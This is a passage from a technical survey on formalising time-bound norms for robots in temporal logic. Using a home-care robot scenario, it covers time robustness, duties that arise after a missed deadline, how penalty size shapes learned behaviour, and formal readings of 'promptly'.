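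In another simulation, the robot also cannot complete all three of its tasks. The planner that maximised time robustness delayed and failed all three. The planner that minimised relaxation dropped the first task and did the other two on time. This may be sensible for a delivery robot. For the home-care robot, it could mean skipping the medicine so that the water and the newspaper come on time, because a dropped task counts for no more than 1, however important it is. Averaging also lowers the score for a violation when the robot completes other tasks on time. The first of the two signals above scores 9/46 on its one task and 9/92 after the researchers add a second task that it completes on time.

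### Planning with time to spare

In the corridor example from the planning section, the robot called exactly at the deadline because arriving one step earlier would have added about 8.3 to the squared distance. If the designer adds a reward of more than 8.3 for each step of spare time, the robot arrives one step earlier, with 30 seconds to spare.

Rodionova and colleagues made time robustness the planner's only objective in 2021. Their method uses extra yes-or-no and integer variables to count how many steps in a row a statement stays true or false. In one simulation, a drone must stay at a height of 20 or more from step 20 to step 30, and at 10 or less from step 60 to step 70. The solver took 0.34 seconds to find a plan with a score of 23. In another simulation, two robots share surveillance of one region and have to recharge on schedule. The solver took 50 seconds to find a plan with a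 score of 14. When the researchers asked for a score of exactly 5 instead of the maximum, it took 2 seconds.

Both scores are forward scores, so they measure how much earlier the robots could start without breaking the formula, but not how much later. The drone stays at height 20 or above from step 20 to step 53. These figures suggest that it reaches that height only at step 20, in which case a delay of a single step would break the mission.

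The 2023 paper by the same group addresses this by measuring in both directions and taking the shorter period. A simulated robot has to be in zone A at some point between steps 10 and 14 and in zone B between steps 19 and 23. The table shows how far the whole plan can shift without violating the formula.

| The planner maximises | Steps early | Steps late | Solving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
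| Forward time robustness | 10 | 0 | 3 s |
| Backward time robustness | 3 | 6 | 5 s |
| The combined measure | 6 | 4 | 12 s |

The first planner reaches zone B at step 23, the last permitted moment, and then stays there as long as it can. A designer who picks the wrong one of the two measures for deadlines therefore gets a robot that arrives at the last moment. The backward measure is right for N1, since a call cannot come too soon after the alarm. The combined measure suits windows that also have an earliest time, and cases where a person may arrive sooner or later than the robot expects. In a test with two drones, the combined plan withstood shifts of 3 steps in either direction and took 36 seconds to compute.

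Shifting a requirement in time can differ from delaying one robot. In *Efficient STL Control Synthesis under Asynchronous Temporal Robustness Constraints* (Yu, Yin and Lindemann, 2023), a blue robot must stay within a fixed distance of a red one from step 6 to step 9. The distance depends on both robots, so moving the whole requirement two steps later differs from delaying only the blue robot by two steps. The paper's planner finds a plan that works for every combination of the robots' separate shifts within given limits on delay and head start.

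Checking every combination of shifts takes many constraints. If two robots can each be shifted by up to two steps either way, each has 5 possible shifts, so 4 time steps give 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 cases. Only 52 of these are distinct, because a robot that is one step late at step 8 is in the same state as one that is on time at step 7. Removing the repeats made the method more than ten times as fast as the naive one in the paper's tests.

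None of these guarantees covers a robot that slows down. *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (2022) notes that time shifts do not include changes in speed. If a weak battery halves the robot's speed, its delay grows with every metre and may soon exceed the shift the plan can withstand.

### Replanning after a near miss

The masking problem takes a different form when a robot replans as it goes, because the worst moment may already be over. Suppose the home-care robot's wheels reach 44 dB at 22:30, which N2 allows. The space robustness of the whole night can then be at most 1, so a plan that keeps the noise at 30 dB until morning scores no better than one that keeps it at 44 dB.

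Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues (2025), in *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic*, propose a measure called robustness-to-go, which scores future moments as usual but gives a past moment plus infinity if the basic statement was true then and minus infinity if it was false. The 44 dB at 22:30 therefore no longer affects the minimum, and the 30 dB plan scores 15. They prove that this measure equals the ordinary robustness of the progressed formula, which describes the requirements the robot still has to meet, so a planner can discard the past signal.

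They compared it with ordinary robustness and with an averaged version, the arithmetic-geometric mean, on two simulated tasks with 50 runs each.

| Task | Ordinary | To-go | Averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay inside a moving circle for 20 seconds | 80% | 96% | 98% |
| Avoid a person and obstacles, and reach a goal between 15 and 20 seconds | 68% | 74% | 72% |

The first row shows a clear gain over ordinary robustness. In the second row, the difference between 68% and 74% is three runs out of 50. A drawback of the averaged measure is that a plan can score well while passing very close to a wall. In one example, the robot starts in a narrow gap, 0.1 metres from the obstacles on each side. It later passes 0.13 metres from the person with ordinary robustness and 0.79 metres with robustness-to-go.

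Robustness-to-go helps after a near miss but not after a violation. Once the vacuum has run, N2 scores minus infinity at a past moment, so every plan for the rest of the night also scores minus infinity. The same is true if the medicine has not arrived by 20:10. The next section covers what the robot should do in these cases.

*Signal Temporal Logic Planning with Time-Varying Robustness* (2024) also avoids a single score for the whole trace, in this case by letting the margin vary during the plan. A tight fit through one doorway then does not determine the margin everywhere else.

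### Lateness and harm

A three-minute delay probably does little harm with most daily tablets, but it can be disastrous in a fire. The measures so far count both delays as three minutes, or divide them by the length of the window. Dividing helps a little, because urgent duties tend to have short windows. With one step per minute and a tolerance of 1, a one-minute delay scores 1/3 on N1 and 1/11 on N3. But a norm to shut the front door within two minutes of the postman's visit would have the same window as N1, so the same delay would get the same score.

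Suppose the smoke alarm sounds at 20:09, while the robot is carrying the medicine. If it delivers the medicine first, the dose is on time and the call is one minute late. If it goes to the phone first, the call is on time and the medicine is 20 minutes late. Delivering the medicine first is better by the largest slip, the sum of the slips and the temporal relaxation score. But if the carer judges that this drug can be half an hour late without harm, all three measures rank the two options wrongly.

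Tumova and colleagues mention weighted STL, in which the designer can give some parts of a formula more importance. If each minute of delay to the call counts 30 times as much as a minute of delay to the medicine, the example comes out correctly. But medicine that is an hour late then counts as exactly as bad as a call that is two minutes late, whatever the drug, because the weight is the same for every minute of delay. Harm often does not grow at a constant rate. It may stay at zero for half an hour and then rise steeply, or jump once and then stay flat, as when the robot puts the bins out after the lorry has gone.

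The designer therefore needs a function from lateness to harm, and it has to come from someone who knows the consequences, such as a pharmacist for the medicine. The logic can approximate this function with a series of deadlines, each with its own penalty. For example, missing F[0, 10 min] medicine could add a penalty of 1, missing F[0, 40 min] medicine another 10, and missing F[0, 2 h] medicine another 100. A planner can then add these up like any other penalties for violations. The formulas determine when each penalty applies, but not how large it should be.

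The function also needs a value for an action that never happens. Time robustness gives one, but it depends on when the log ends. If the medicine never comes and the log ends at 06:00, the forward score is −9 hours 50 minutes, and a longer log would make it worse. On this scale, a late dose always scores better than no dose. But if the next dose is due at 08:00, a dose at 07:30 may be more dangerous than skipping one.

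## What should a robot do after it has missed a deadline?

At 20:10 in the home-care log, the ten minutes for delivering the medicine had run out and the robot had not delivered it. What it should do next depends on the norm. The duty may lapse, as a baker's duty to deliver a wedding cake does once the wedding is over. It may persist, so that the robot should deliver the medicine late. The robot may have to provide a substitute, such as a half dose, or it may have to notify or apologize to someone.

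To write these cases as formulas, let "missed" stand for reminder ∧ G[0, 10 min] ¬medicine, which is true at the time of a reminder if the person takes no dose within the next ten minutes.

| After the missed deadline | Formula for what is still owed | On the night's log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The duty lapses | None | Nothing left to break |
| The duty persists | G(missed → F[10 min, 1 h] medicine) | Kept: dose at 20:13 |
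| A substitute is owed | G(missed → F[10 min, 30 min] half dose) | Broken: the robot gave a full dose |
| A notice is owed | G(missed → F[10 min, 15 min] tell) | Kept: notice at 20:14 |

In every row, the log still violates the original norm, G(reminder → F[0, 10 min] medicine). If the duty lapses, the robot may give a late dose but doesn't have to. If a late dose would be dangerous, the designer has to add a ban, such as G(missed → G[10 min, 8 h] ¬medicine), which the dose at 20:13 would violate.

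After 20:10, N3 requires only that the robot tell the carer, so a robot that does this at 20:14 meets the requirement even if it never hands over the medicine. A carer who also wants the late dose needs both formulas. She may also want the time window for the notice to start earlier. If the dispenser jams at 20:02 and the robot tells her at 20:03, F[10 min, 15 min] tell is false unless the robot tells her again after 20:10. The early warning is more useful to her, and it satisfies F[0, 15 min] tell.

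An obligation that comes into force because another one was violated is called a contrary-to-duty obligation, and it is easy to confuse with an exception. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) discusses a standard example in which a cottage must have no fence, any fence it does have must be white, and a cottage by the sea may have a fence. The seaside rule is an exception, so a fence of any colour is fine there. The rule about white fences is a contrary-to-duty obligation. Inland, a white fence is better than a brown one, but it is still a violation. In the same way, sending the notice at 20:14 was better than staying silent, but the dose was still late.

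A duty that persists after it is violated causes a puzzle in logics of obligation. Someone who breaks a promise ought to apologise and may still have to keep the promise. Many logics combine these into a single duty to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it, which makes no sense. Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Computational Model for Pragmatic Oddity*, allow such a combination only if neither duty depends on the violation of the other. Clock deadlines remove much of the puzzle, because "medicine by 20:10" and "medicine by 21:00" are different requirements. At 20:11, a robot that missed the first can still meet the second and report that it was late.

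### Why one formula is not enough

The obvious way to write N3 is to join its halves with "and":

- Timely: G(reminder → F[0, 10 min] medicine)
- Notice: G(missed → F[10 min, 15 min] tell)

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022), in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the contrary-to-duty part of such a formula is idle. For N3 the proof is short:

1. Any trace that satisfies "Timely and Notice" satisfies Timely.
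2. On any trace that satisfies Timely, a dose follows every reminder within ten minutes, so "missed" is never true. An if-then formula whose condition is never true is satisfied. The trace therefore satisfies Notice, and so it satisfies "Timely and Notice".

The joined formula is therefore true on exactly the same traces as Timely, so deleting Notice changes nothing. The joined formula does not make a planner tell the carer after 20:10, as with the planner in the planning section that had already lost one norm.

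Joining the halves with "or" causes the opposite problem. The formula G(reminder → (F[0, 10 min] medicine ∨ F[10 min, 15 min] tell)), which an earlier section used for N3, is logically equivalent to Notice alone, so it doesn't require the robot to be on time. A robot that never hands over any medicine can satisfy it by sending a notice every evening.

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni prove this in general for what they call weak compliance, where a trace may violate a norm if it meets the duty that follows from the violation. The proof assumes that no other norm depends on the original duty and that the follow-up duty has no follow-up of its own. They consider weak compliance suitable for legal compensation, as in the Privacy Act example, but not for a well-known pair of norms from philosophy: do not kill, but if you kill, kill gently. Weak compliance would allow anyone to kill as long as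 they did it gently.

They show both failures with the travelling merchant from the section on learning. His "pacifist" norms are to stay out of dangerous areas and, if he is in one, to negotiate with the bandits by giving up his goods. The only way from his home to the market leads through a dangerous area. Full compliance reduces to G ¬danger, so he can never leave home. Under weak compliance, his best route goes through both dangerous areas, although he could avoid one of them. The researchers worked out these routes by hand from the formulas and did not train an agent on them.

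### Separate penalties

The simplest remedy is to give each norm its own violation specification and penalty, which the automata apply as described in the section on learning. For N3, F missed could carry a penalty of 10, and F(missed ∧ G[10 min, 15 min] ¬tell) a further penalty of 20.

| Evening | Timely and Notice | Timely or notice | Penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dose at 20:08 | True | True | 0 |
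| Dose at 20:13, notice at 20:14 | False | True | 10 |
| No dose, notice at 20:14 | False | True | 10 |
| Dose at 20:13, no notice | False | False | 30 |

The penalties distinguish between a punctual robot, a late robot that reports its lateness, and a late robot that does not. They do not distinguish a late dose from no dose unless the designer also adds a penalty for breaking the persisting duty, which has a one-hour limit.

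Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan tested the idea on the pacifist merchant in 2024, with a penalty of 5 for being in a dangerous area and 120 for being attacked there without unloading his goods. They made him keep moving towards the market, so he could not avoid the first dangerous area by staying at home. He unloaded his goods there, whereas without norms he fights. Later he took a safe route instead of one with more resources that crossed a second dangerous area. He therefore obeyed the prohibition on dangerous areas when he could, and followed the contrary-to-duty obligation to unload when he could not avoid violating it.

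This result depends on resetting the automaton after each violation. Without a reset, the merchant would keep incurring a penalty of 5 at every step after the first area. If ten steps remained, his penalties would total 50 on either route, so the dangerous route would add no further penalty. With the reset, he incurs a penalty of 5 only if he enters the second area. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan note that he would not have avoided the second area without the reset.

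However, the penalty of 5 was probably not his only reason to stay out. If he had goods with him, entering would also have meant losing them or paying 120. One run with one pair of penalties is not enough to separate these reasons.

In the 2026 Pac-Man experiments, one set of norms combined the "hungry" deadline and the "vegan" ban with a duty to give up a turn after eating a ghost. Agents trained without norms failed to give up the turn about 3.4 times per game. Neufeld and colleagues report these averages for agents trained with the norms.

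| Method | Ghosts eaten, per game | Turn not given up, per game | Deadline missed, per game | Games won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 1.10 | 0.003 | 0.033 | 90% |
| DQN | 0.86 | 0 | 0.119 | 77% |

The agents almost always met the obligation that followed a violation, but it was easy to meet, because standing still for a turn loses one point and a ghost is worth 200. The other two norms also conflicted, so most games included a violation and the agents had plenty of practice. A home-care robot that is seldom late would seldom practise giving the notice, so its designer should make it miss deadlines on purpose during training.

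### Chains and rankings

Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, build the order of duties into the logic with the operator ⊗, a version of which appeared in the Privacy Act example. In the chain a ⊗ b ⊗ c, a is obligatory. If the agent violates a, b becomes obligatory and makes up for the violation, and if the agent also violates b, c becomes obligatory. For N3 the chain is "medicine in time ⊗ tell the carer". Unlike "or", ⊗ is not symmetrical, so "tell the carer ⊗ medicine in time" would make the notice the main duty and the medicine the remedy.

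A chain also grades evenings by the first duty in it that the robot met. In the table above, the dose at 20:08 gets grade 1, both evenings with a notice get grade 2, and the silent evening fails the whole chain. *A Reduction in Violation Logic* (Lang, 2020) shows that a substantial part of the logic can be translated into classical modal logic, which already has an operator for obligation. For that part, the chain is a more convenient notation but adds no expressive power. Some rule languages have a similar "otherwise" clause, which a later section covers.

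A planner that works with temporal formulas can get the same effect from a ranked list:

1. G(reminder → F[0, 10 min] medicine)
2. G(missed → (F[10 min, 1 h] medicine ∧ F[10 min, 15 min] tell))
3. G(missed → F[10 min, 15 min] tell)

The planner looks for a plan that satisfies the highest-ranked formula it can. Before 20:10, that formula requires the punctual dose. Once the deadline has passed, it requires the late dose with a notice, or the notice alone if the dispenser stays jammed. The ranking works because the planner tries the formulas one at a time. Any trace that satisfies one formula also satisfies those below it, so joining them with "and" would make the lower ones redundant again. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan mention a 2023 planner by Li, Rahmani and Fu that combines ranked preferences over formulas with a relation similar to ⊗, though it does not deal with norms directly.

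Plans are harder to rank when their outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one plan delivers on time with probability 0.90 and otherwise delivers late without a notice, because the robot gets stuck in a room with no signal. Another delivers on time with probability 0.85 and otherwise delivers late with a notice. A strict ranking puts the first plan ahead because it is more likely to be on time. But with penalties of 10 for lateness and 20 for failing to give notice, the first plan's expected penalty is 0.10 × 30 = 3, while the second's is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. Most carers would prefer the second plan.

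Hatschka and colleagues combine weights with a strict ranking in answer set programming, where a solver searches for sets of facts that fit a list of rules. Some rules are weak constraints, which a solution may break for a penalty. Each has a weight and a level, and the solver minimises the total weight of the broken constraints at the highest level before considering the next. The paper encodes a contrary-to-duty obligation as a weak constraint that adds a penalty when the agent has not done what it ought to have done and the solution contains no duty to make up for it. The encoding has no clock, so for N3 a monitor would have to supply the fact that the deadline has passed.

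### How soon and for how long the robot recovers

After the vacuum ran at 23:00, every plan for the rest of the night scored minus infinity on N2 under the robustness-to-go measure from the previous section. A planner therefore needs another score to prefer stopping the vacuum to leaving it on. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, score how soon a signal recovers from a violation and how long it then stays recovered. Their formula for the resilience of a requirement φ is:

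R(φ) = ¬φ U[0, α] G[0, β) φ

The formula is true if φ becomes true again within a time α and then stays true for at least a time β. Its score is a pair of numbers: α minus the recovery time, and the time φ then stayed true minus β. Here are three versions of the night, each evaluated at 23:00, with φ = quiet, α = 5 minutes and β = 60 minutes. The log has one step per minute and ends at 06:00.

| The vacuum runs | Recovery takes | Quiet then lasts | Score |
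| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23:00 to 23:02, as in the log | 2 min | 418 min | (3, 358) |
| 23:00 to 23:08 | 8 min | 412 min | (−3, 352) |
| 23:00 to 23:02 and again from 23:30 | 2 min | 28 min | (3, −32) |

Chen and colleagues compare two pairs by their signs first. A pair with two positive numbers ranks above a pair with only one, so (1, 1) is better than (−2, 3), although 3 is more than 1. If both pairs have the same balance of positive and negative signs, one is better only if it is at least as good on both numbers and better on one. The log therefore ranks above both other nights, but neither of those ranks above the other. The method leaves such pairs unranked because it has no rule for weighing a quick recovery against a lasting one. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, a follow-up paper from 2022, uses the pairs to choose control actions.

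Simpler formulas do not capture all of this. G quiet is false on all three nights. G(¬quiet → F quiet) is true even if the vacuum pauses for only one minute every hour. F[0, 5 min] G[0, 60 min) quiet is closer, but a later recovery within the first five minutes can satisfy it even if the first recovery was too short. Suppose the vacuum runs at 23:00, pauses at 23:01, runs again at 23:02 and then stops for the night. This formula is true, but R(quiet) is false because the first recovery lasted only a minute.

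To cover every violation in a period, Chen and colleagues suggest G R(φ), which is too strict if read literally. The room is quiet at 22:59 but becomes loud a minute later, so R(quiet) is false at 22:59. G R(quiet) is therefore false of any night on which a quiet room becomes loud. The formula G(¬quiet → R(quiet)) avoids this problem by applying R only when the room is loud.

Resilience suits maintenance obligations such as N2. The second number means little for a single dose, since a dose cannot be undone, but it becomes useful over a longer period. If φ is "the latest dose came on time", a robot that is late on Monday recovers by giving Tuesday's dose on time, and β can require it to stay on time for a week.

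### When a penalty becomes a price

A robot that learns from penalties will break a norm whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. Suppose the reminder comes while the robot is cleaning before guests arrive. Finishing the cleaning is worth 12 to the robot but makes the dose late, and sending a notice subtracts 1 for time and effort. Let p be the penalty for a late dose and q the penalty for a missing notice.

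| Plan | Value | With p = 10, q = 20 | With p = 12, q = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop cleaning and deliver on time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finish cleaning, deliver late, send a notice | 12 − 1 − p | 1 | −1 |
| Finish cleaning, deliver late, stay silent | 12 − p − q | −18 | −20 |

When q is above 1 and p is below 11, the robot's best plan is to break the norm and send the notice. In general, to deter a violation, the penalty has to exceed what the robot gains from the violation minus what it loses by making the reparation. Raising q to 1,000 makes the notice more certain but does not reduce the lateness.

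If the designer treats the notice as an exception, no penalty is large enough to deter lateness. Under the method for exceptions in the section on learning, the robot would receive a reward of p for the notice, which cancels the penalty. Delivering late with a notice would then be worth 12 − 1 − p + p = 11, whatever p is. The robot would deliver late whenever doing so gained it more than 1. The formula that joins the dose and the notice with "or" has the same effect.

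Pac-Man agents also respond to the size of the penalty. When Neufeld and colleagues raised the penalty for eating a ghost, the number of ghosts eaten and the score both fell, then levelled off. Before that point, the agents accepted the penalty in exchange for the points from eating ghosts. The search yielded a penalty of 1,637, about eight times the points for eating a ghost.

It can be acceptable for a robot to miss a deadline and take the penalty. If a pharmacist judges that a few minutes' delay does little harm, and the carer considers 10 a fair measure of that harm, a robot that finishes the cleaning for a net gain of 11 makes the choice the carer would have made. Likewise, a parcel service can deliver late and refund the postage if its customers have agreed to this. Whether taking the penalty is acceptable for N3 in general is less clear, because the carer gets the notice while the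 resident bears the delay. For N1 it is unacceptable, since nothing the robot does afterwards makes up for a missed emergency call.

A penalty that is fair for an occasional lapse may also be too low for a habit. If guests come every evening, the robot gains 1 by being late every evening. The designer could make the penalty grow with each late dose in the same month, for example 10, then 20, then 40. The robot would then be late at most once a month for a gain of 12. This requires an automaton that counts late doses.

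The alternative is to rank the norms above the robot's ordinary task. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) tested a learning method that compares actions first by their expected violations and uses the game's ordinary rewards only to break ties. The method worked whatever the size of the penalty, because doubling every penalty leaves the order of the actions unchanged. Under such a ranking, the robot stops cleaning even if finishing is worth 1,000. If it misses the deadline anyway, it still sends the notice, because that avoids a second violation. But the robot would not start to clean if that carried any chance of a late dose, which is the same problem as the car that never leaves its garage.

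## What does "promptly" mean to a robot?

N1 set a deadline of two minutes, but people often say "soon" or "promptly" instead. Suppose the carer tells the home-care robot to come promptly when the resident rings a bell. In plain LTL the norm would be G(bell → F come), which the robot satisfies even if it comes the next morning. In MTL it could be G(bell → F[0, 30 s] come). A robot that arrives after 31 seconds then breaks the norm and one that arrives after 29 seconds complies, although the resident would hardly notice the difference.

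Logicians have proposed at least four other readings. The table applies them to an evening when the resident rings three times and the robot comes after 10, 20 and 40 seconds. Each step of the trace lasts 10 seconds, so the delays are 1, 2 and 4 steps.

| Reading | Formula | 10 s | 20 s | 40 s | Whole evening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed limit | G(bell → F[0, 30 s] come) | True | True | False | False |
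| Prompt-LTL | G(bell → Fₚ come) | k ≥ 1 | k ≥ 2 | k ≥ 4 | True, with k = 4 |
| Parametric | G(bell → F≤x come) | x ≥ 1 | x ≥ 2 | x ≥ 4 | Smallest x is 4 steps |
| Discounted | G(bell → Fη come) | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Fuzzy time | G(bell → Soon come) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

### Some limit, whatever it is

In *From Liveness to Promptness*, Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi extend LTL to Prompt-LTL by adding an operator Fₚ, "prompt eventually". Fₚ come is true with bound k if the robot comes at this step or within the next k steps. A system satisfies a Prompt-LTL formula if a single k works at every step of every trace the system can produce.

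Now suppose that the robot's delays grow by one step each time: (bell, come, bell, –, come, bell, –, –, come, …). Every ring gets an answer, so G(bell → F come) is true. The prompt version is false because, whatever k someone proposes, ring number k + 1 waits k + 1 steps. (Kupferman and colleagues remark that promptness plays no role within a single trace. That is right for one "eventually" on its own, but not for one inside an "always", as this trace shows.)

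The logic addresses designers' habit of writing "eventually" when they mean "within some limit that I don't know yet". Kupferman and colleagues show that this shorthand is unsafe. For example, a television might stay quiet for any length of time, may make one loud noise, and then stays quiet forever. On every trace it eventually becomes quiet for good, but no single limit covers all the traces, because the noise can always come later.

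If every possible trace of a robot in a finite model of a house satisfies G(bell → F come), the robot's delays cannot grow without limit. If it could stay away for more steps than the model has states, it would visit some state twice, and it could then repeat that loop forever without coming. The prompt version adds something when the plain formula is true only under an assumption, such as "the corridor always clears in the end". *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) makes this point about programs that take turns on a shared processor, which can guarantee promptness only if there is a limit on how long each one waits for its turn. A robot that shares a lift with visitors needs a similar limit on its wait for the lift.

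To build a controller for a Prompt-LTL formula, a program colours the steps of each trace in alternating red and green blocks. It requires the colours to keep alternating and each prompt duty to be met within roughly two blocks. Both requirements can be written in ordinary LTL. A controller with n states cannot stay in one colour for more than n + 1 steps without looping, so it meets every duty within 2n + 2 steps. Synthesis is therefore in the same complexity class as for LTL, but the guarantee is weak, since with 1,000 states and 10-second steps the limit is about five and a half hours.

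### A limit left as an unknown

*Parametric Temporal Logic for Model Measuring* (Alur, Etessami and colleagues, 1999) replaces the number in a formula with a variable, as in "the robot comes within x steps of the bell". Its algorithm decides whether any value of x makes the formula true of a system and, if so, finds the best one. *Monitoring Parametric Temporal Logic* (Faymonville, Finkbeiner and Peled) describes how to measure such values while the system runs. On the evening in the table, the smallest x that makes the formula true would be 1 after the first visit, 2 after the second and 4 after the third.

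Asarin, Donzé and colleagues (2012), in *Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties*, do the same for STL, where the limit on the measured quantity can also be unknown. For example, G(bell → F[0, s] distance ≤ p) has two unknown limits, s in seconds and p in metres. If the robot on its slowest visit was 3 metres from the bed after 20 seconds and 1 metre away after 40, then the pairs (20 s, 3 m) and (40 s, 1 m) both fit. Neither is stricter than the other, so the answer is a set of pairs, which Asarin and colleagues call the validity domain. The domain for several traces is the overlap of their domains.

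Computing the domain exactly is slow. For a formula with three unknowns that requires a signal to recover from a disturbance and stay recovered, the exact method took 84 seconds on 16 readings and did not finish within its ten-minute limit on 32. A second method tests selected values, much like a binary search, which works because raising a limit can only make the formula easier to satisfy. It gave an approximate answer for 1,024 readings.

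Either way, the result describes what the robot does. If the designer adopted the smallest x as the norm, the robot's slowest visit would count as prompt by definition, so the limit has to come from something other than the robot's behavior.

### Scores that fall with delay

*Discounting in LTL* argues against a yes-or-no limit because there is no sharp line between "near" and "far". It uses a value between 0 and 1 instead. The designer picks a discounting function η, which keeps falling towards 0, and the value of Fη come is η(i) if the robot first comes after i steps. The table uses η(i) = 0.9ⁱ, which gives 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 for the 40-second visit. With η(i) = 1/(i + 1), another function from the paper, the three visits score 0.5, 0.33 and 0.2. The function 0.9ⁱ removes a tenth of the value at every step, while 1/(i + 1) removes half at the first step but only 9% at the tenth.

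As with the discounted "since" for refusals, a threshold brings back the fixed limit. If a carer requires a value of at least 0.7, the robot has exactly 30 seconds. The score is more useful to a planner that tries to raise it, since coming after 10 seconds scores higher than coming after 29. But, as with robustness, the score is that of the worst moment, so after the 40-second visit the evening's score cannot rise above 0.66. Averaging the visits would restore the incentive to come sooner, but the paper proves that adding an averaging operator to the logic makes some of its basic problems undecidable.

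Frigeri, Pasquale and Spoletini (2012), in *Fuzzy Time in LTL*, define operators for the vague words themselves. Fuzzy logic lets statements be partly true, but earlier fuzzy temporal logics kept time strict, and at least one recent logic still does. *Time to Reason* (2026) grades "eventually" by how strongly the statement holds at any later step, so a visit after one step and a visit after a hundred score the same. Frigeri and colleagues instead use a penalty function that starts at 1 and reaches 0 after a fixed number of steps. With penalties of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, three of their operators work as follows:

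- "Soon" gives full marks at the next step and then falls, so the three visits score 1, 0.75 and 0.25. A visit after five steps scores 0.
- "Within 3 steps" gives full marks up to the third step and falls after that. The visits score 1, 1 and 0.75.
- "Almost always" may ignore some failures, at a price for each. If the robot never answers a fourth ring, "always within 3 steps" scores 0 for the evening. "Almost always" can drop that ring and scores 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56.

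"Soon" skips the present step, so it scores a visit in the same step as the bell 0, whereas "within 0 steps" scores it 1. Frigeri and colleagues nevertheless state that the two are equivalent. The score also depends on how "or" is defined. Some versions of fuzzy logic add up partial truths, so a robot that arrives after two steps and stays would score 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25, capped at 1, and count as perfectly prompt.

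Frigeri and colleagues call their semantics arbitrary, though reasonable. A designer who uses either kind of score still has to choose a whole curve rather than a single number.

### Fitting a limit to examples

A designer can set the limit using the judgment of the people who wait. Suppose the resident labels six visits as prompt or late. The designer then wants an x for which G(bell → F[0, x] come) is true of the prompt visits and false of the late ones.

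| Delay | The resident's label | What x must satisfy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 s | Prompt | x ≥ 10 |
| 15 s | Late | x < 15 |
| 20 s | Prompt | x ≥ 20 |
| 30 s | Prompt | x ≥ 30 |
| 45 s | Late | x < 45 |
| 60 s | Late | x < 60 |

No x satisfies all six conditions, because the 15-second visit was "late" and two slower ones were "prompt". The designer can look for the x that gets the fewest labels wrong:

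| Value of x | Labels it gets wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10 s | 3 |
| 10 s up to 15 s | 2 |
| 15 s up to 20 s | 3 |
| 20 s up to 30 s | 2 |
| 30 s up to 45 s | 1 |
| 45 s up to 60 s | 2 |
| 60 s or more | 3 |

Any limit of at least 30 seconds but less than 45 gets only the 15-second visit wrong. *An Efficient Formula Synthesis Method with Past Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) similarly fits formulas to labelled data by counting correctly identified labels. Increasing the limit, x, can add visits that count as prompt but never removes any, which lets a program skip most candidates when a formula has several unknowns.

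The labels do not determine which limit in the range to choose. Asarin and colleagues learn from positive examples only. Here those would be the three prompt visits, and the tightest limit that fits them is 30 seconds. They also note that a value deep inside the permitted range may be safer, since a tight one fails at the slightest disturbance. A limit of 37 seconds would leave room on both sides, but without the late visits the range would have no upper end, so it would be unclear which values were deep inside it.

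The designer should also ask about the 15-second visit before treating its label as a mistake. If the resident rang because she had fallen, 15 seconds was too long, so the label is right and the formula lacks a second trigger with a shorter time limit. An algorithm that counts errors would discard this label, the only evidence of the missing trigger.

### What people expect

*A Noise-Robust Turn-Taking System for Real-World Dialogue Robots* (2025) cites several studies of robot response times, including "How quickly should communication robots respond?" by Shiwa and others (2008). *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) tested animated characters instead of robots. The 54 participants talked with characters that answered at one of three speeds, but were not told that the speeds differed. The character that took 1.5 seconds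 was the favourite of 31 people, compared with about 18 if speed had made no difference, and 33 disliked the one that took 6.5 seconds. Still, 23 of the 54 did not pick the fastest character, so a limit fitted to the majority would not describe everyone.

The limits people apply differ widely between activities:

- In conversation between people, a gap of more than 0.2 seconds can already pass for hesitation or confusion, according to work by Clark that *Wait for It* (2026) reviews.
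- In many computer interfaces, people find delays of over 2 seconds unacceptable. The same review reports that people searching the web on a phone tolerate about four times the delay that they accept on a desktop, up to 7 to 10 seconds.
- When people steer a mobile robot from a distance, they first slow it down significantly as the delay grows from 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, and their accuracy drops in the same range, as *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) found. This is a limit on control, not on courtesy.

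*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) concludes from earlier research that such thresholds shift with the task, people's expectations, and whether the system gives an informative cue while they wait. Faster is not always better, since some experiments found that waits of about 2 seconds can raise arousal and impair accuracy, while waits of 8 to 9 seconds bring strain and frustration.

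For the bell, the finding about cues suggests splitting "promptly" into two duties: G(bell → (F[0, 2 s] answer ∧ F[0, 45 s] come)). The robot must say it is on its way within 2 seconds of the bell and arrive within 45. The evidence supports the first number better than the second, because these studies concern replies and controls, and someone waiting for a robot to cross a house may judge time quite differently.

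### "In ample time" at sea

Vague time limits also occur in law. The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGs) require vessels to act "in ample time". In 2021, Krasowski and Althoff used temporal logic to express the rules for encounters between two power-driven vessels on the open sea. Depending on whether the vessels are crossing, meeting head-on or overtaking, a vessel must either give way or hold its course.

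In the later version that *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) uses, the duty to give way depends on this condition:

¬encounter ∧ G[Δt, tₚ] encounter

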